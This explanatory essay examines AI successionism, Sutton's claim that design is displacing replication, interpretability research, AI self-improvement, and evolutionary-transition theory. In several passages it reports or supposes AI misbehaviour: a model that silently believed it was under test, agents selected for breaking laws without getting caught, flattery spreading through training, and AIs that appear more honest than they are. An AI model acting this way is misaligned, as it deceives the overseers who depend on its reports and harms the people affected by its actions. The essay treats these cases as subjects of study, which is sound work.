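In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit allows that some future humanity may want to hand over to AI. But individual people could become much wiser than they are now, and humanity as a whole could improve even more, so he would want that to happen first. He would regard a handover that a wiser humanity chose after long reflection as very different from one that competition forced on people.

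He also accuses successionists of defending the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, when their position needs the claim that the form people will get if they do nothing is good. Similarly, a person might think she should retire at some point without wanting her employer to dismiss her today.

### Why successionist ideas spread

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionist ideas catch on. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A typical AI researcher knows the argument that AI more powerful than humans could end in disaster, yet she is helping to build it and thinks of herself as a good person. She may be sad that her skills will soon be worth little and may not want to end up on the losing side of history. She has also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

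Kulveit thinks people under this kind of strain keep recombining ideas they have already met, and repeat the combinations that relieve it. He sorts these ideas by their effect. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, for example by emphasizing its cruelty. Others raise the standing of AIs, such as Sutton's remark that parents guide their children but do not treat them as machines to control. A third kind makes the outcome seem like destiny. Together, they let the researcher believe that she is a hero on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Kulveit suggests that chatbots that claim to be conscious and form close bonds with their users get people to spread such ideas for them.

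Kulveit's account implies that successionism should be most common among people who work on AI or know those who do, and should grow as powerful AI gets nearer. The guests at Faggella's symposium and Teslo's acquaintances in San Francisco fit this, but they would also fit a rival explanation, that people who work closely with AI are the first to see what it can become. Kulveit offers no survey or experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

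Even if he is entirely right about the psychology, it doesn't follow that successionism is false. Suppose a man lives below a dam and would hate to move, so he has a strong motive to believe that the dam is sound. His motive has no bearing on whether it is sound, and the way to find out is to have an engineer inspect it.

His motive does affect how much weight other people should give his opinion. If he would have called the dam safe whether or not it was, his neighbours learn nothing from hearing him say so. Similarly, if Kulveit is right, the fact that many people at AI companies are at peace with succession is poor evidence that it would be good, though their arguments still need to be answered.

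Kulveit accepts this. He says he is setting aside whether the ideas are true, although he believes they are false and dangerous, and he lists some counter-arguments in an appendix. A commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since believing that the world is in danger and that you are among the few who can save it also makes you a hero. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom.

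### The positions compared

The table compares these positions and Sutton's on the four parts of his claim. Hanson and the supporters of handover don't rely on the first part, about the history of the universe, so they could change their minds about it and keep their views about AI.

| Position | Design is displacing replication, a cosmic step | Succession is inevitable | Succession is good | Researchers may build towards it |
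|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it could go badly | Yes, but change should be voluntary |
| Faggella: a worthy successor | Shares the cosmic outlook, but rests his case on consciousness and potentia | Humans will not lead for ever, but a worthy successor is not assured | Only if the successor is conscious and keeps generating new value | Only towards a worthy successor |
| Hanson: AIs as descendants | Plays no role | Large changes in values are, with or without AI | Not worse merely because the descendants are AIs | Yes; strange future values are no special reason to stop |
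| Handover, as in Alexander's case | Plays no role | Some supporters think so, once superintelligence exists | Control succession is, if the AI is truly benevolent | Only with good grounds to trust the AI |
| Agüera y Arcas: symbiosis | Sees growth by joining, where Sutton sees displacement | No; culture and individual decisions matter | Partnership is; domination is the wrong model | Towards partnership |
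| Lasting human control | Can accept or reject it | No; people can still coordinate | No, or not until a wiser humanity chooses it | No; present-day people have no right to decide this for everyone |

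## Is design really replacing replication?

Sutton's contrast between minds that people copy without understanding and minds that people design combines three separate questions:

1. Does the thing come about by copying?
2. Does its maker understand how it works?
3. Do new versions arise because somebody changes it on purpose, or by blind variation, meaning accidental changes that nobody aimed at any result?

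A bacterium and a car answer these questions in nearly opposite ways, which makes the contrast look natural. Other cases are more mixed.

| | Does it come about by copying? | Does its maker understand how it works? | How do new versions arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, a cell copies its DNA and divides | No | Blind variation |
| Child | Partly, as a new mixture of copied genes | No | Blind variation in the genes, though parents and teachers also shape the child on purpose |
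| Car | Not from another car, but a factory makes many from one plan | Yes | Deliberate alteration |
| Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton | Yes | The original designer does, but the machines that build later ones do not | Deliberate design at first, then blind variation |
| Trained AI model | Training produces the first one, and the rest are exact copies | The learning method, yes; what the model has learned, only in part | Deliberate changes to the method and data, and automatic adjustment of the weights |

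Even the car involves some replication. If a car sells well, the company will build more from the same plan and base next year's plan on it. That makes the plan an active replicator by Dawkins's definition, like a good cake recipe.

Design is an alternative to blind variation, not to copying. Design and blind variation are the two ways to arrive at something new, and copying can then make more of what either produces.

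A training program repeatedly calculates which way to adjust each of an AI model's weights so that the model does slightly better, and then adjusts it. These changes aren't blind variation, but they aren't deliberate alteration either, because no engineer chose them or could explain why a particular weight ended up at 0.013 and not 0.012. In 2015 Sutton credited design with "great strides" that biology can't make. Training proceeds by small steps, as evolution does, and the strides come when engineers change the learning method.

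### A designed machine that replicates

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. Taylor and Dorin, in their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, explain that he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard problems in science and engineering, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. He wanted machines that could pass mutations on to their offspring, not just make more of themselves as a growing crystal does.

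The obvious way for a machine to copy itself leads to a regress. Suppose a machine builds whatever its plan describes, and the plan describes the machine. The new machine will have no plan of its own unless the first plan also describes a second. The second plan would then have to describe a third, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the plan in two ways. His machine has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit that coordinates them, and it carries its own description on a tape. It reproduces like this:

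1. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and builds what they describe, which is another building unit, copying unit and control unit.
2. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page in a language nobody in the office can read.
3. The new machine gets the new tape and can start again from the first step.

The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine copies it separately.

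Mutations occur in the tape. Suppose the tape also describes a drill, and a copying error makes the described drill longer. The machine that receives the faulty tape still has the shorter drill, because its parent built it from the correct tape. Its offspring will have the longer drill, and so will all their descendants. If longer drills help such machines get metal, they will become common although nobody designed them. Von Neumann showed that heritable changes like this could produce machines that perform more complex tasks than their parents.

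Von Neumann's automaton is therefore both designed and a replicator. Living cells follow the same scheme, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells. He described the scheme some years before biologists worked out how DNA carries it out.

Von Neumann's automaton existed only on paper in his lifetime. His detailed version was laid out on a grid of squares, and one machine with its tape took up about 200,000 of them, far more than computers of the time could handle. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared about forty years later. Von Neumann had also set aside energy supply and damage repair, which a physical machine would need. So his design proves that a designed thing can replicate and evolve, but gives little idea of how hard it would be to build one out of metal.

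Other designers have deliberately left improvement to evolution. Taylor and Dorin describe the experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, who from 1953 filled a row of computer memory with numbers that copied themselves under simple rules. In experiments in 1959 and 1960, when two groups of numbers competed to copy themselves into the same place, a simple board game decided the winner, with part of each group serving as its strategy. In several runs the groups got better at the game, though the results were inconsistent and in one run a parasite stopped its host from improving further. Barricelli designed the rules and left the strategies to evolve, a division of work similar to the one in Sutton's meta-design.

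Machines can also reproduce in ways that animals can't. The book's closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, suggests that a builder could aim mutations at a chosen goal, or that a parent machine could copy everything it had learned into its offspring. A parent could even design a better successor. When the chapter was written, its authors knew of no serious scientific work on machines that design themselves, but several AI laboratories are now working on them.

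### How much the makers understand

Sutton told Patel that designed minds are ones people understand. This is hard to reconcile with *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton described how building human knowledge into AI systems repeatedly helped at first and later held progress back. Researchers who programmed their own knowledge of chess into computers were dismayed in 1997 when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

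Besides his main lesson about general methods, Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is a reason to prefer meta-design. But people who use meta-design will make minds whose contents they did not choose and may not understand, and a mind will gain more of these contents as it discovers more for itself.

Sutton's best reply is that a designer needs to understand only the principles. A brewer who understands fermentation can choose the yeast, sugar and temperature, and change them to make a stronger beer, without knowing what each yeast cell is doing. We would still say she understands brewing. By the same standard, someone who understands how an agent learns understands the agent well enough to design it.

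Sutton hopes that these principles will turn out to be short. According to The Tech, he said in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026 that the core of a generally intelligent agent, unlike the Windows operating system, might take "something like five pages of code". His candidate is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent sets itself sub-problems, as a baby does when it tries to get a toy to make the same sound again. For each sub-problem, the agent learns a way of behaving that solves it, called an option, and learns what that option leads to.

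He told the same audience that he couldn't yet show OaK working on a large scale, because researchers still lack a reliable way for neural networks to keep learning. So he doesn't yet have even the understanding of principles that his reply relies on.

Five pages of perfectly understood code would still leave a lot unknown. The rules of chess are shorter, yet someone who knows them all may have no idea what a grandmaster will do next. The comparison with brewing also fails here, because yeast cells all do much the same thing and a brewer loses little by ignoring individual cells. An agent might behave well in every respect except for one goal it has learned, and that goal could determine what it does with power. Sutton's reply justifies calling such an agent designed, since people chose how it learns, but those people don't have a car designer's control over the result.

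Interpretability researchers examine the internal activity of trained networks to find out what the networks have learned. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. According to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work a year earlier.

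Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two extra copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry real information about the snapshot.

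Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using this method found cases in which the model believed it was taking a test but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

A small example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows how partial the understanding can be. Researchers asked a model what colour grass is and found two internal features (patterns of activity with an apparent meaning) that both seemed to stand for "green". When they suppressed one, the model answered "red", but when they suppressed the other, it still answered "green". The second feature turned out to be about the codes that web designers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer only when they asked for the code for green.

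The team then collected ten groups of features that looked alike in this way and asked an AI model to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. They scored its rankings from 0, which is perfect, to 1, with random guessing at about 0.5. With the usual descriptions of the features, the model scored 0.446, little better than guessing. Information about what each feature influences later in the network improved the score to 0.355. The researchers had chosen these groups to be confusing, so most features may be easier to tell apart.

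Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the evidence behind their long-held belief that a network crams unrelated ideas into the same neurons, the small units it consists of. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a "neuron pole". In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and he warns against relying on the exact numbers. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects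 at least some of the work to carry over.

If Cammarata is right, the contents of trained networks are less hopelessly complex than *The Bitter Lesson* suggests, and Sutton's claim that people understand designed minds is more plausible. But knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of knowing what the whole network will do. Similarly, someone who knew the job title of every employee at a large firm would still struggle to predict whether it will buy a competitor next year.

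All of this research is about language models, which Sutton doesn't regard as the minds of the future. The agents he wants would probably be harder to understand, because they would keep learning while in use. A few days after researchers examined such an agent, it could have set itself new problems and learned new ways to solve them.

### Selection among copies

An AI model is much easier to copy than to understand. A developer trains it once, at great expense, and then copies its weights onto as many machines as needed. The copies are exact and, as Sutton expects of robots, include everything the original learned, so replication is more faithful in AI than it ever was in animals.

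AI models are also active replicators, because their own qualities affect how many copies exist. If customers prefer one model to another, its developer will run more copies of it. Some safety tests examine whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer without human help. That ability would make the agent more independent of people, but an agent can be a replicator without it. A gene is a replicator even though it can't copy itself without a cell, and *The Next Evolution* stresses that all reproduction depends on the surroundings.

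Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks this exposes AIs to natural selection even though people build them. His argument in Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rests on three conditions, none of which mentions biology:

- **Variation.** AIs differ from one another. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one might tell them never to get caught.
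- **Retention.** Later AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what they already have.
- **Differential fitness.** Some traits lead to more copies than others. An agent that sometimes breaks the law without getting caught has more options than one that never does, so it may earn more for its owner, and other companies may copy it.

When all three conditions hold, the traits that lead to more copies become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Hendrycks adds that this could happen quickly. A human generation takes decades, but developers or the AIs themselves could produce new versions of an AI in days or even minutes.

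The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that one variant makes up 1% of all running copies and that its numbers grow 10% a month faster than those of its rivals, so the ratio of its copies to theirs is multiplied by 1.1 every month. After *t* months:

share ÷ (1 − share) = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 1.1^*t*

The variant's share is about 3% after one year, 9% after two, 50% after four and 91% after six. Someone who looked only at its share during the first two years might think it unimportant. The calculation doesn't include the variant's origin, so the result is the same whether engineers planned every detail or the advantage was an accident of training.

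In practice, few companies would keep the same model in use for 48 months, but a trait can outlast any one model. If users tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, developers who train each new model on users' ratings may pass flattery from one model to the next for years without intending to.

One reply to Hendrycks is that people do much of the selecting, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Human selection turned wolves into dogs, which are much friendlier to people. If people keep deciding which AIs to copy, they might get helpful ones in the same way. But breeders select for what they can see. They bred bulldogs to have flat faces because they liked the look, and many bulldogs now have trouble breathing. Similarly, companies choosing among AIs can see how honest an agent seems much more easily than how honest it is.

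Another reply is that exact copying creates no variation by itself. A developer can check that every copy matches the original, so a model doesn't accumulate errors as a line of bacteria does. According to *The Next Evolution*, many people who work on self-replicating factories try to keep their machines from evolving. Hendrycks describes how something similar would work for AI if a well-meaning laboratory, "OpenMind", found the secret of human-level AI and sold it so cheaply that nobody developed a rival. Its researchers' intentions would then shape nearly every powerful AI. He considers this very unlikely. Several large developers compete today, and even if each keeps its own copies identical, customers can still choose between developers.

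Hendrycks proposes counteracting selection by designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what AIs can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. These measures could change which traits selection favors. For instance, if courts fined companies heavily enough whenever their agents broke the law, law-abiding agents could spread the most.

His claim that selection acts on AIs is better supported than his claim that it will make them selfish. The three conditions for selection already hold to some extent, because models differ, developers build on earlier ones, and customers prefer some to others. Whether selfish AIs do best depends on who decides what to copy and how easily an AI can deceive whoever decides. People still make most of those decisions, but the comparison with dog breeding would no longer apply if AIs made them instead.

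### How far AI now designs AI

Sutton's age of design will fully arrive only when designed minds design further minds. In one version of this, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI develops its own successor, the successor develops the next one, and so on. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is partway there. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic thinks an AI that designs its successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

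More code may not mean faster progress, because much of it could be unimportant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the rate of progress at Anthropic in a November 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

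Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Around the start of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

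People are still closely involved in much of this work. Huxiu's survey *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes there go through with little human interaction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that speed up its research but perform unevenly.

Huxiu describes several experiments in which AI systems tried to improve themselves. In most, the system changed the software around the model, such as its tools, memory and working procedures. ELITE, one such system, raised its score on a software engineering test from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. Another experiment let a mid-sized model edit its own weights. The model improved over eight successive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired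 a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on a test with images from 7% to 70%. Smaller models that tried to edit themselves gained nothing or got worse.

These results came sooner than Sutton's June 2025 forecast in Singapore suggested. Today's systems fall well short of the designers he had in mind, which would act without prompting, but they already do part of the work of designing AI. Most of them are language models of the kind he calls a dead end.

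Their way of designing also has much in common with evolution. Huxiu counts a change as self-improvement only if later versions inherit it, so an agent that thinks longer about one question and then starts afresh on the next hasn't improved itself. This is Hendrycks's condition of retention. The system also has to propose changes and test which ones help. In one study that Huxiu cites, testing took between 75% and 94% of the total cost. Human engineers test their work too, but a designer who understood exactly what a change would do could test much less. An AI that improves itself this way makes informed guesses, keeps the ones that work, and copies the result.

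## Does the universe have stages, and is this the next one?

Even if design comes to dominate on Earth, that would be a change on one planet. Sutton ranks it with the formation of stars, planets and life, so he needs a reason to count it as a stage of the universe.

A change could count as one of the universe's great transitions because it happens in many places, because later changes depend on it, or because its effects reach far beyond where it began. Star formation meets all three criteria, since stars formed in every large galaxy, made the elements in rocky planets, and send their light across the universe. Flowering plants transformed life on land, but as far as anyone knows they had no effect beyond the Earth.

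Sutton relies mainly on the idea that each stage provides what the next one needs. But providing the materials doesn't make the next stage happen. Sutton's wording allows for this, since he told Patel only that planets "can give rise to life".

### Three ways to divide one history

Others have divided cosmic history differently. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser described four ages in *From Cosmos to Intelligent Life* (2012), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil described six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

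| What happens | Sutton's stages | Gleiser's ages | Kurzweil's epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first atoms, stars and galaxies form | Dust and stars | Physical | Physics and chemistry |
| Planets form and complex molecules build up | Planets | Chemical | Physics and chemistry |
| Life begins and spreads | Life | Biological | Biology |
| Animals evolve brains | Life | Biological | Brains |
| Humans make tools and art | Life | Cognitive | Technology |
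| Humans build minds | Designed entities | Cognitive | Merger of technology and human intelligence |
| Intelligence spreads through the cosmos | No entry | No entry | The universe wakes up |

Gleiser was addressing astrobiologists, who study life in the universe, so he starts a new age whenever matter organises itself in a new way that leads towards intelligent life. He includes a chemical age because life depends on heavy elements that collected on planets and combined there. Kurzweil starts a new epoch when information comes to be stored in a new medium, such as DNA, brains or machines. He therefore gives brains their own epoch but puts stars and planets in the same epoch as the Big Bang. Stars and planets take up two of Sutton's four stages.

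The lists differ most on AI. Sutton starts a new stage with it. Gleiser's cognitive age began on Earth with the first modern humans, about 200,000 years ago. He describes it as the age of thinking assemblies of biomolecules "and possibly beyond", so it would include AI. All three men could agree about what happened and when but still divide it into different stages, just as one historian might divide a city's past by its rulers and another by how its people travelled. Only the second historian would start a new period with the first railway.

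Gleiser acknowledges that his divisions are rough. He calls the boundary between the chemical and biological ages blurry, partly because primitive cells may have had a metabolism before they had genes. He also points out that the processes behind each age continue once started. Stars, for example, are still forming. In his scheme, then, a new age can begin without an old one ending, and replicators could continue to exist in a cognitive age full of machines.

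He dates the cognitive age from the first signs of intelligence anywhere in the part of the universe that could have affected us. If Sutton's age of design were dated the same way, it might have begun in another galaxy billions of years before humans existed.

A classification can be more than a matter of taste if it makes predictions. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table, he left gaps and described the elements that should fill them. Chemists found one of these, gallium, within a few years. None of the lists of cosmic stages has had a comparable success. Someone who knew only about dust, stars and planets could not have worked out that life came next, because the step from stars to planets has little in common with the step from planets to life.

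Kurzweil's list does extend into the future, and he gave dates, expecting human-level AI by 2029. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* dismisses his calculations as obsolete because researchers are still far from understanding or simulating the brain. This is a weak objection, since AI has advanced a great deal without either. But even if Kurzweil turns out to be right, it will be because of his projections of computing power, since he could have made the same forecast without the first four epochs.

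### What biologists count as a major transition

Sutton also told Patel that the change was "a major transition". Biologists use this phrase for a particular kind of event, and they have argued for thirty years about which events qualify.

The theory comes from Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who proposed in *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995) that life became more complex through a series of changes in how living things store and transmit information. In their book of the same year, they added that after many of these transitions, things that could once replicate by themselves could replicate only as part of a larger whole. For example, the distant ancestors of a skin cell lived and multiplied on their own, but a skin cell today depends on a body, which passes on its genes through eggs or sperm.

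Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list. It now has seven entries:

1. The first cells, which enclosed genes that had been separate
2. The genetic code and the bacterial type of cell
3. Cells with a nucleus
4. Plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight
5. Many-celled plants, animals and fungi
6. Animal societies such as those of ants and termites
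7. Human societies with language

He had added plastids to the list and removed sex, which he now treats as part of the origin of cells with a nucleus. He conceded that anyone can draw up such a list however they like, but said the crucial question is how the items on it belong together.

The main complaint about the original list has been that it lacked theoretical unity, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Language, for instance, changed how information passes between people, but it didn't merge free-living people into a larger organism. The philosopher Samir Okasha would drop the information criterion. He argues in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that the remaining events would be objectively similar to one another, which gives a general theory of them some chance of success. Szathmáry replies that the two criteria belong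 together because new kinds of organism often need new kinds of inheritance. When an animal's cells divide, for example, they have to pass on whether they are liver or muscle, although they all carry the same genes.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set a stricter test for a major transition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They require that the members of a group can no longer replicate outside it, and that they have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither. Sutton's four stages also have a weakness that West and colleagues criticise in the old habit of dividing the history of life into an age of fishes, then of amphibians, then of reptiles: each succession needs a separate explanation.

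### Applying the criteria to AI

AI does well on the storage and transmission of information, because copying a model also copies everything it has learned. Szathmáry also distinguishes limited heredity, which can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. A neural network with a million weights, each restricted to two settings, could take 2^1,000,000 forms, which is about 1 followed by 301,030 zeros, and large models have far more weights. But these strengths come partly from computers in general, which could already copy files perfectly. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wondered in the 1990s whether electronic storage was bringing about another transition.

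AI fails the criterion about replication. People can still have children without AI. AI models depend on people and data centres to copy them, but they always have, so they haven't lost an ability to replicate independently, whereas the ancestors of skin cells did. Recipes have always needed people to copy them too, and nobody thinks that recipes and cooks have merged into one organism.

People and AI do divide labour, and together they can do work that neither could do alone. So can a farmer and a tractor, so dividing labour can't be enough by itself. As for conflict, people and AI systems are nowhere near sharing interests the way the cells in one body do. For example, two companies that use the same model may be trying to bankrupt each other.

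Szathmáry thinks a population is on its way to a major transition if units that used to reproduce independently join together, benefit from working together, and pass on information in a new way. Humans and AI meet the last two conditions but not the first. Okasha's definition requires the first, so by that definition AI is not a major transition so far. It is less clear whether AI is one by Szathmáry's definition, because he never required every transition to have every feature.

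*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* also stresses that simpler forms of life coexist with more complex ones after a major transition. Bacteria-like cells are still the most abundant organisms on Earth, billions of years after cells with nuclei first appeared. So when Sutton suggests that future minds "may not be replicated at all", he is describing something that hasn't happened in any biological transition.

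A defender of Sutton can fairly answer that the biological theory was not made for the kind of change he describes. Szathmáry doesn't count the origin of the first replicators as an evolutionary transition, because evolution by natural selection could not happen before they existed. Yet their origin was at least as important as any transition on his list. If replication really ended, that change would also fall outside the theory, because natural selection would end with it. The age of design could then still be important, but Sutton couldn't use the biological transitions to support his claim, because his transition would be of a different kind.

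### Could humans and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks AI could take part in a major transition of the ordinary kind. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he starts from the idea that outside circumstances can make a group evolve as a unit before it can reproduce as one.

He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. His colleagues put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used two samples from each survivor to start new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities instead, both strains persisted. The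 walls of the wells and the researchers' rule let each community have offspring, even though the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate at the start.

A law could do the same for people and their AI devices by requiring every child to receive a device loaded with what the parents' devices had learned. Families would then differ in their combinations of person and AI, children would inherit those combinations, and some combinations would lead to more children than others. Natural selection could act on the pair without anyone putting AI into human DNA. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. Unlike an inherited hammer, an AI device can learn from its owner and change what the owner does next.

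Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". The arrangement could start soon, but its evolutionary effects would be slow. The bacteria completed their 35 rounds in about ten weeks, while 35 human generations take around a thousand years. People would also have to keep the AI they inherit instead of swapping it for a better one, which is hard to imagine when companies release new models every few months. The walls of the wells prevented this kind of mixing among the bacteria.

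Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg took the idea further in a September 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared humans and AI with the two microbes that merged to form the first cell with a nucleus. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their suggestion that humans could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg cite as early signs AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, but people also depend heavily on electricity. Joint reproduction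 by humans and AI would distinguish a new individual, and nobody has observed that yet.

In a later paper, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguished three ways in which AI might become involved in human evolution:

- AI systems might persist and change without reproducing, while altering which humans do well. He thinks today's language models broadly fit this description.
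- AIs might form lineages of their own, which then become partners of humans, as the two ancient microbes did.
- Children might inherit AI from their parents, as in his example of the devices.

Only the last two could produce a new individual. When a company replaces a model with an improved version, Rainey sees one system that has been updated, while Hendrycks sees a new generation descended from the earlier one. Hendrycks's description seems better where several companies compete, since selection then has many variants to act on.

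Rainey's most plausible example involves businesses rather than families. Ordinary businesses compete, but they seldom have offspring that closely resemble them. If a firm stored its routines, training and decision-making methods in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and the market could select among lineages of firms. This could happen much faster than human generations pass. Firms would tend to hire and keep people who went along with the AI's decisions. Rainey warns that humans could end up subordinate, like mitochondria in a cell, even though they had created the AI.

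Such a composite would not necessarily be one mind. A lichen, for example, is a fungus and an alga that live as a unit, but they are not generally thought to share a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make the composite a cognitive individual.

If Rainey is right, the next major transition would take place among replicators. Humans and AI would become parts of a larger thing that reproduces, varies and undergoes natural selection, as cells became parts of animals. Sutton instead expects a transition away from replicators. The same AI systems could contribute to either outcome, so their growing importance isn't enough to show that design is replacing replication.

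### Machines elsewhere in the universe

Evidence from other planets would be the best test of whether design is a stage in the universe's history. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, has argued that the universe may already be "postbiological", meaning that most of its advanced intelligence is machines. In *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003), he reasoned that some civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, that technology changes much faster than bodies do, and that a civilisation able to improve its intelligence will do so.

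The argument depends on how long civilisations last. Suppose a typical one spends 500 years with radio before it hands over to machines, and the machines then last a million years. An astronomer who found one at a random time would have about one chance in 2,000 of seeing its biological phase. If every civilisation destroyed itself within 300 years, though, all those existing at any moment would be biological. But if just one in a hundred reached the machine phase and the rest still died out that early, machine civilisations would outnumber biological ones by more than 30 to 1.

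Nobody has found any civilisation of either sort. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was, and Gleiser's figures show why the question is hard. The galaxy is about 13.2 billion years old, but a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. Machines should find such journeys easier than animals, since they could switch themselves off on the way. Finding none is therefore more surprising if civilisations usually produce machines that want to spread.

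Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave an influential answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the result is.

The three researchers show this with a simplified example. Suppose that the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying their average values, 0.1 each, gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is negligible. But if several of the factors are in fact close to zero, the product will be tiny. When the researchers repeatedly drew each factor at random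 from its range, the galaxy came out empty about 21% of the time.

The real uncertainties are much larger, especially about how easily life begins. After accounting for them and for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humans are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe.

So we can infer little from the silence about what civilisations do once they exist. If the galaxy has had a thousand technological civilisations and none has produced machines that spread visibly, such machines are clearly not the usual next step, but if it has had only ours, the idea has never been tested there. The silence counts against the combined claim that civilisations are common and that they usually produce conspicuous, expanding machines, but we can't tell from it which half is wrong. It is also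 consistent with machines that stay near where they were built or that use no signals we would recognise. Many searches concentrate on a narrow band of radio frequencies near those that hydrogen and hydroxyl emit, because astronomers guess that other civilisations would choose it too.

That leaves the Earth, and one planet can't establish a general sequence. It is also a biased sample, because only a planet with intelligent beings can have anyone on it to write a list of stages. If life on a million other planets never got beyond microbes, nobody there would write a list that ended with microbes. Gleiser notes that life on Earth remained single-celled for about 3 billion of its 3.5 billion years, which hints that the later steps are not automatic.

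Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently would suggest that life begins easily, because it would have begun twice around one star. It would still give us no evidence about whether life leads to designed minds. We don't have even one complete case of that step, since minds that design further minds only partly exist on Earth.

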